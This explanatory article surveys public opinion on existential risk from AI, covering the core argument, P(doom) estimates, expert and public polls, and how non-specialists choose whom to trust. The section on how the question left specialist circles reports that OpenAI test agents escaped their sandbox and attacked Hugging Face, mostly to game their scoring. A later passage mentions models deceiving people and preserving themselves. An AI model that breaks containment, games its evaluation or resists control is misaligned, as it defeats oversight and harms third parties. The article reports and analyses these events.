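# Public engagement with the debate about existential risk from AI

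## What the debate is about and how it reached the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. For decades, the debate about it took place mostly among computer scientists and philosophers. Now pollsters, campaigners, companies and, before the November 2026 elections in the United States, candidates ask the public whether AI could destroy humanity and what to do about it. Most of the people they ask are non-specialists, which here means anyone, including a heart surgeon or a judge, who neither builds AI systems nor studies their risks professionally.

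The definition combines two distinct outcomes, extinction and disempowerment. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause extinction, notes that a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify if some people survived. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. Many published probabilities cover both outcomes, so readers can easily mistake them for the chance that everyone dies.

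### The argument, and the grounds for doubting it

Most versions of the argument rest on four premises.

1. Companies will build AI systems more capable than people at most of the things that give people power, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what their developers intended (misalignment).
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so such a system will tend to gather resources and remove obstacles, people included (instrumental convergence).
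4. People will then be unable to take back control, and the loss will be permanent.

The idea that machines might overtake people is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", since it could design its own successors. He added a condition that people tend to leave out, which was that the machine had to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that a speaker reminded the audience of this condition at the 2026 meeting of the Curve, a yearly gathering of AI researchers, executives and campaigners in Berkeley.

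AI systems now help to improve AI systems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, but adds that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers have been split for years on whether AI could cause one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds of being right, as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey.

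Misalignment can arise because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing out its goals line by line. The system may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developers intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument to researchers, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

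The same researchers were less confident about the step from odd goals to seeking power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one for which the median answer fell below an even chance. This is a weak point in the argument, because people have a much better chance of finding and repairing a misaligned system that doesn't try to gain or keep power, though an outcome that is less likely than not can still be well worth worrying about.

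Scripps News asked several people in the field how software could kill people, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a human into building a deadly virus and releasing it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Xing's objection carries weight against extinction by plague, but much less against disempowerment, which may not need a weapon. In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described a slower route to the Los Angeles Times, in which people hand over more and more power to AI as it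 automates more of the economy and society.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more general criticism, which Scripps News also reported. She argues that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and that without this it comes to resemble a religious claim. Her criticism seems right about the conclusion, which nobody can test in advance, but less so about the premises, since researchers can test how often existing systems' goals go astray and how the systems then behave.

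Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms AI does now, such as lost jobs and environmental damage. This distraction argument could be true even if the risk of extinction were high, so it should be considered separately from the doubts above about how likely extinction is.

### What a P(doom) is

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Here, "very low" means under about 1 per cent and "very high" means over about 50 per cent. Well-known computer scientists and writers hold views at both extremes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, considers such a catastrophe less likely than an asteroid strike, according to an article in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage but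 says that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, everyone will die.

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe means little unless the person giving it states the outcome, the period and the policies assumed. For example, a hypothetical person, Anna, believes that if governments leave AI companies alone, there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. She thinks that once it exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that people permanently lose control, and that in a third of those cases everyone dies. For simplicity, this example assumes that any catastrophe would happen as soon as superintelligence exists.

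| What Anna estimates | Sum | Her P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, no new regulation | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Extinction only, by 2100, no new regulation | 0.9 × 0.2 × ⅓ | 6% |
| Extinction only, by 2050, no new regulation | 0.5 × 0.2 × ⅓ | about 3% |
| Extinction only, by 2050, with regulation that halves the danger | 0.5 × 0.2 × ⅓ × ½ | under 2% |

Anna has not changed her mind about anything between the top row and the bottom one.

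Real figures shift in the same way, often without notice. New Humanist gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as 10 per cent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also gives it as 10 per cent, but potentially within a decade, and mentions no condition.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, under different assumptions about policy. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That number fell to five when they assumed that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. "Catastrophic" meant roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far below the scale of an existential risk.

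### What AI researchers answer

The figure that journalists and campaigners have quoted most comes from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023. They contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, took part. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

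| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it cannot be the likelier of the two, yet its median, in the last row, is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but it is hard to see the group's answers as measurements of a settled belief. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and they cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly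 six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey series, has since run another round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had moved only to 18.3 per cent. About a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and the survey team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

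The middle half of the answers ran from 1 per cent to 25 per cent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania treats this spread as the main finding, because an outsider can usually trust a consensus of experts and here there is none. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found similar disagreement in a smaller, more recent survey in November 2026, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

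Asking a chatbot does not resolve the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 question. The median was 10 per cent, and the answers varied far less than those of the human experts. But the models learned from overlapping bodies of human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence of anything beyond what that writing contains.

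### How the question left specialist circles

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known early book to make the argument. People in the technology industry read it, and the subject also drew some wider interest. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the first survey in its series was the sixteenth most discussed scientific paper in the world in 2017.

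The larger change came in 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept the statement to one sentence because they believed that people found it difficult to voice such concerns. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Hinton, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). After that, it was harder to dismiss the worry as a fringe concern.

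The issue did not stay in the headlines. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents the case in its starkest form. But for most of the two years before September 2026, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument while attention went to AI's possible effects on the economy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek.

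In July 2026 there was an incident that anyone could follow. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents got out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how they were being scored and game the test. Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own.

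The incident gives some support to the argument for existential risk. It is a fair example of misalignment, since the agents pursued a good score by means that nobody had authorised. Breaking into a company to improve a test score is also the sort of intermediate step one would expect from instrumental convergence. But the incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control. Pariser writes that it reached a public far from the conference venue.

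Employees of the AI companies also spoke up. More than 1,300 staff and leaders at the top laboratories signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Much of the coverage omitted his statement, reported in a Eunews opinion piece, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals and that his concern was the pressure of the race.

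Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

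On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing shared safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and coordinating with China where possible. He also said the democratic laboratories should not slow down by more than America's lead over China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Eunews, while President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering.

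Experts were already alarmed before that September. The researchers who gave a median of 10 per cent did so in December 2024, before the book, the incident and the resignation. The audience had changed, and most of the people in it had no way to check the premises themselves.

Specialists disagree widely about the risk, which raises the question of how non-specialists form a view. Another question is whether public participation makes collective decisions better or worse, since a large public can correct the blind spots of a small industry or repeat one prominent mistake. A third is whether a person's own estimate of the risk should determine whether they take part at all. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent may think the subject isn't worth their time, and someone who puts it at 95 per cent may think it is too late to make a difference.

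## What the public believes, and what a poll answer measures

Polls about AI and human extinction have produced figures from 4 to 73 per cent, largely because pollsters ask about four different things. Awareness means connecting AI with human extinction without a prompt. Stated probability is how likely a person says the catastrophe is. Concern means saying, when asked, that the risk is worrying. Salience is how high a person ranks the issue against others, for example when voting. People often have one of these without another. A retired teacher who has never thought of AI as a cause of extinction may still tell a pollster that the idea worries her, and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

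### Awareness

The clearest evidence on awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know more about existential risks. It asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who writes AI, robots or computers as aware, but treats "technology" as too vague. The share of respondents counted as aware rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in August 2026.

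The sample is small, at 300 people, and comes from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Chance can move a figure like 34 per cent by about five points in either direction in a sample of this size, so the ten-point rise since December is probably real, at least among Prolific's users. The Existential Risk Observatory also trusts the increase, but it doesn't consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously.

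The question also requires more than awareness. Someone who knows the argument well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more probable will give those as their three answers and be counted as unaware.

Even so, 34 per cent is probably too high for the American public as a whole. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 1,128 US citizens a list of eleven possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16 per cent chose robots or AI, 55 per cent nuclear war and 34 per cent climate change. Four months later the Observatory's figure for AI was higher, at 24 per cent, although its respondents had to think of causes unaided, which one would expect to lower the figure. This is partly because YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each, whereas the Observatory asks everyone for three.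 The rest of the difference may be because people on Prolific hear more about technology than most.

### Stated probability

In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Nine per cent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". When the same people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

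Earlier that month, YouGov had found that 44 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, twice the figure Rethink Priorities reported for the next 50 years. Public opinion can't have changed that much in two weeks. As Rethink Priorities points out, YouGov's question had no time limit, so people may have been thinking of the very distant future. The answer options also differed, and "somewhat likely" is probably easier to agree to than "moderately likely".

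By late October 2025, the share of US adults who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity had passed half in one poll, with 53 per cent of 1,770 respondents saying so between 23 and 27 October (Yahoo/YouGov 2025). They had already answered at least nineteen other questions about AI, on subjects from fake online content to romantic relationships with chatbots. The technology site Android Central headlined its column *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, although the 53 per cent had only called this likely.

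The widest survey of how much risk people see from AI ran on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. Public First, a research firm commissioned by Politico, questioned more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Among the 2,064 Americans, 17 per cent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Depending on the country, 55 to 65 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 22 to 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026).

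These answers are difficult to convert into probabilities. Anna, the hypothetical person who puts extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent if there is no new regulation, could reasonably call that risk moderate. She could also call it significant, since few people would board a plane with a 6 per cent chance of crashing, or low, since it probably won't happen. Her answer also doesn't show how she feels about the risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the same poll, but the people in that majority had rated the size of the risk, and their most common answer was "moderate".

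ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran the most recent national poll with an extinction question, surveying 2,545 US adults on 9–13 October 2026. Ipsos used a panel that it recruits by random selection, which generally represents the public better than a panel of volunteers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent). Almost twice as many as for extinction, 62 per cent, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That resembles the gradual route to disempowerment that Krueger described, though it isn't quite the same as a permanent loss of control.

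### Concern

The largest of the recent figures is for concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of US adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all adults, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned.

The question is about a threat, which is not yet a catastrophe, and "could potentially" allows for almost any probability above zero. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly say that she is somewhat concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. Rethink Priorities argued in 2023 that people may interpret a question about concern as being about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they actually feel. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives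 about any negative effects of AI, and 72 per cent said little or not at all.

The 73 per cent also includes people who fear other people more than they fear machines. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned respondents more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. So most of the public doesn't seem to be thinking mainly of the argument from misalignment and instrumental convergence. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, a worry that includes harms far short of human extinction.

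Other polls measure a broader unease. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of US adults said that AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. People could give these answers because they fear extinction, or just as easily because they fear for their jobs or their children's schooling.

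### How 27, 53 and 73 per cent can all be right

In the early summer of 2026 the American magazine The Argument obtained a much lower figure, with 27 per cent of registered voters thinking it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This survey asked for a different judgement from those that found 53 per cent in October 2025 and 73 per cent in September 2026, which also differed from each other, so the gaps between the three figures need not mean that public opinion swings wildly or that some of the pollsters made a mistake.

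| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults, 23–27 October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | Likely | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationally, published 30 September 2026 | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

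Suppose that 100 Americans answer all three questions on the same day, and that they hold the following views.

| People | What they believe | Extinction likely? | AI likely to destroy humanity? | Concerned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | AI will probably kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 26 | AI will probably ruin civilisation, but some people will survive | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Both outcomes are unlikely, but even a small chance is worrying | No | No | Yes |
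| 27 | The risk is too small to worry about, or they have no opinion | No | No | No |
| Total "yes" | | 27 | 53 | 73 |

Nobody in this group contradicts themselves, and nobody changes their mind between questions.

The example shows that the figures are compatible, but real opinion may not divide this way. The difference between 53 and 73 per cent is easy to explain, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. The difference between 27 and 53 per cent is harder to explain, because both surveys counted people who said "likely". It seems doubtful that a quarter of Americans deliberately distinguish the destruction of humanity from its extinction. Some of the difference may come from the seven months between the surveys, the answer options, or the fact that The Argument questioned only registered voters.

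Earlier questions in a survey may also influence answers about extinction. YouGov tested this in April 2023, after critics objected to a survey in which 46 per cent of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The critics said the earlier questions had primed people, since one was about AI overtaking human intelligence and another mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov repeated the survey with 1,000 citizens, but removed the question about AI's intelligence, moved the one about profound risks to the end, and asked first about extinction from any cause. It also listed AI among nine possible threats and allowed people to say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46 per cent were concerned.

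This is good evidence that the surrounding questions had little effect. The repeat had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have missed a small shift but not one of twenty points. But YouGov left the central question almost unchanged, so its test can't rule out an effect from replacing "will cause the end of the human race" with "could potentially threaten human survival". In two polls that same month, 44 and 22 per cent thought extinction likely, which suggests that the time limit and the answer options matter a good deal.

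There is also some evidence that people form their answer when they hear the question. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43 per cent were concerned. When it asked about AI ending the human race, 46 per cent were concerned, even though AI is only one possible cause. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, so some of the concern that pollsters record may not have existed before they asked.

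Polls differ much less in the share of people who give the strongest answer than in their headline totals. In the American polls of May to October 2026, 27 per cent called extinction likely, 33 per cent saw a high risk of it, 37 per cent considered the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and 38 per cent were very concerned. The totals differ mostly because some include milder answers such as "moderate" or "somewhat". A reasonable estimate is that about a third of Americans take the risk very seriously, and that roughly another third will choose a milder answer if a pollster offers one.

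### Salience

Few people who expect AI to cause extinction treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's survey, only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction therefore put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these small shares imprecise, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to consider AI a top issue.

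The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter allowed only two choices may put AI third, behind prices and healthcare. Others may care deeply but see no way for their vote to affect AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times).

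Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The survey by Rethink Priorities offers some support for this, as people's daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. One possible reason is that people find job loss easier to picture than extinction and think they can do more about it.

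Salience also depends on wording. In another Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). Asking about the next five years probably favours a new technology, whereas asking about today's issues favours the cost of living. AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, carried out in spring 2026. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, while AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh (Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026).

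Respondents face no consequences for how they answer these questions. Exit polls, such as NBC's in November 2026, come a little closer to measuring what motivates people to act, because their respondents have just voted.

### Change over time

Measuring a trend in public opinion requires asking the same question at different times, ideally of the same people. In 2023, 44 per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would end the human race, and in 2025, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two questions were worded differently, so these figures alone do not show that the belief became more common.

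For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel of US adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The questions didn't cover extinction.

| View | February–March | June–July | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
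| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their own area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only the change in opinion about data centres is clearly larger than chance would produce. This fits the idea that people's views change fastest on things they can see near their homes, while their general view of AI stays much the same.

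An average can stay stable while people change their answers in opposite directions. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact, given four months apart, was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. That allows for a lot of change. But the correlation for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66, and some of the change there must come from people remembering or rounding differently. People's opinions of AI thus seem about as stable as their reports of their own habits, and more stable than random answers would be.

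The second wave closed on 19 July, too early to capture the reaction to Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which covers that period, found in late September that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen earlier, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

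More people seem to have connected AI with extinction during 2026, while the public's overall view of AI hardly changed. The evidence for this increase is thin, since it rests on two samples of 300 people. If the increase is real, people added extinction to a list of possible harms without becoming gloomier about AI as a whole. Polls also can't establish whether the warnings caused the increase. That requires experiments that show a message to some people and not to others.

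### Party, age and country

Democrats are now more worried than Republicans, although the gap is modest by American standards. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH). In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's, even though Trump has played down such fears. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that 17 per cent of each candidate's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

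The partisan gap reverses when people have to choose from a list of threats. In the August 2025 survey, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats named AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov). This is probably because respondents had only three choices, and 56 per cent of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. A list can therefore make Republicans look more worried about AI than Democrats when they are only less worried about another threat.

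Younger adults are more concerned than older ones about AI ending humanity. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 60 per cent of Americans under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap has little to do with AI, since it was about as wide for the end of the human race from any cause (62 and 29 per cent). Older people were just as worried as younger ones about nuclear weapons and world war. However, Rethink Priorities found in the same month that the oldest group was the most in favour of an AI pause.

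Surveys disagree on whether frequent users of AI worry about it more than non-users do. In 2023 YouGov found that 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used AI. By 2026 Chapman University had found that heavy users worried less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly reports that 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 per cent of non-users. The 2026 surveys asked about different harms from those in the YouGov poll, so frequent users may still be more afraid of extinction. The users of early 2023 may also have been younger and more interested in the debate than the people who use chatbots today.

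Differences between Western countries are small. In Politico's survey, nearly two-thirds of people in the United States, France, Britain and Canada saw at least a moderate risk, as did more than half in Germany and Spain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose from its list of causes, between 9 and 16 per cent chose AI, and nuclear war came first in every country (YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*). There is much less evidence about what people outside the West think of extinction risk. On AI in general, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from it. Optimists do not necessarily dismiss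 the risk of extinction, since a person can expect great benefits from a technology and still think it dangerous.

### Support for precautions

Many more people want precautions than expect a catastrophe. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Asked about the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

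Support for a pause is lower, but it exceeds opposition in all of these polls. In 2023 YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it cited the open letter, and 60 per cent when it cited both the letter and its critics. Rethink Priorities, whose wording was more neutral, found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. In September 2026 Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Americans preferred the pause by 48 to 31 per cent (The Express Tribune), and support across the six countries ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain (Digi24).

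Too few people think extinction is likely to account for these majorities. Some supporters are presumably thinking of jobs or hacking, and others may think that even a small chance of extinction justifies some delay.

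## How non-specialists form a view

People with no technical training can form a view about AI and extinction by trusting somebody, watching films, hearing about incidents, using chatbots, or working through the argument. Most people probably combine several of these. Trust matters most because the other routes partly depend on it. For example, someone who reads that AI agents attacked a company has to trust the journalist, who has to trust the investigators.

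### Whom people trust

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 US adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 47 per cent for the general public and 36 per cent for Congress. For the chief executives of AI companies, 13 per cent trusted them "a lot" and 34 per cent did not trust them at all. The 13 per cent excludes people who answered "some", so the gap between executives and scientists is smaller than it looks.

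Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less than opinions of climate scientists, so Democrats and Republicans may both still listen to a warning from an AI scientist.

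Warnings from executives are less persuasive. In July 2026 the firm Engagious played focus groups a script that cited the fears of Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, so this is weak evidence about conservatives in general. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because an executive who says his product could end the world may be sincere or may be advertising how powerful it is.

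Most people hear from experts only through the press. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news articles by the kind of AI risk they covered and found that the share of articles on each kind differed between countries, except for privacy and security. Readers' sense of which dangers are serious may therefore depend on where they live. But counting articles doesn't show what readers believe, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes a lack of research on how politically biased news affects people's views of AI risks.

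### Choosing between experts who disagree

Trusting scientists doesn't help much when they disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, while Yann LeCun dismisses it. Bengio told New Humanist that people may not get the decades to respond to AI that they had with climate change. Non-specialists can't use credentials to choose between these views, because the three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

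Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Someone who has no idea how to calculate an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day, and so learn whose predictions to trust. Predictions of extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be left to check whether they came true. Non-specialists can only look at smaller claims. By late 2025 Bengio was pointing to early signs that AI models could deceive people and act to preserve themselves, and the attack on Hugging Face the following July fits his broader worry about systems that escape human control. That counts slightly in his favour, but LeCun could accept every detail of the attack and still think extinction absurdly unlikely.

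Bengio's record also includes decades of not worrying about the danger. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes an interview in which he asks why neither he nor Hinton thought about it earlier, and says, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". He has judged the danger poorly, either then or now.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company funding. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when New Humanist reported his view, so he had a stake in the technology's reputation. Hinton had left Google in 2023. Bengio describes a subtler interest that all three share, since it hurts to accept that your life's work might be dangerous. He and Hinton reached their conclusion in spite of it. But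 warnings bring attention, and Goldman points out that a research community may exaggerate its findings to win funding. On balance, this test favours Hinton and Bengio, though a person with a conflict of interest can still be right.

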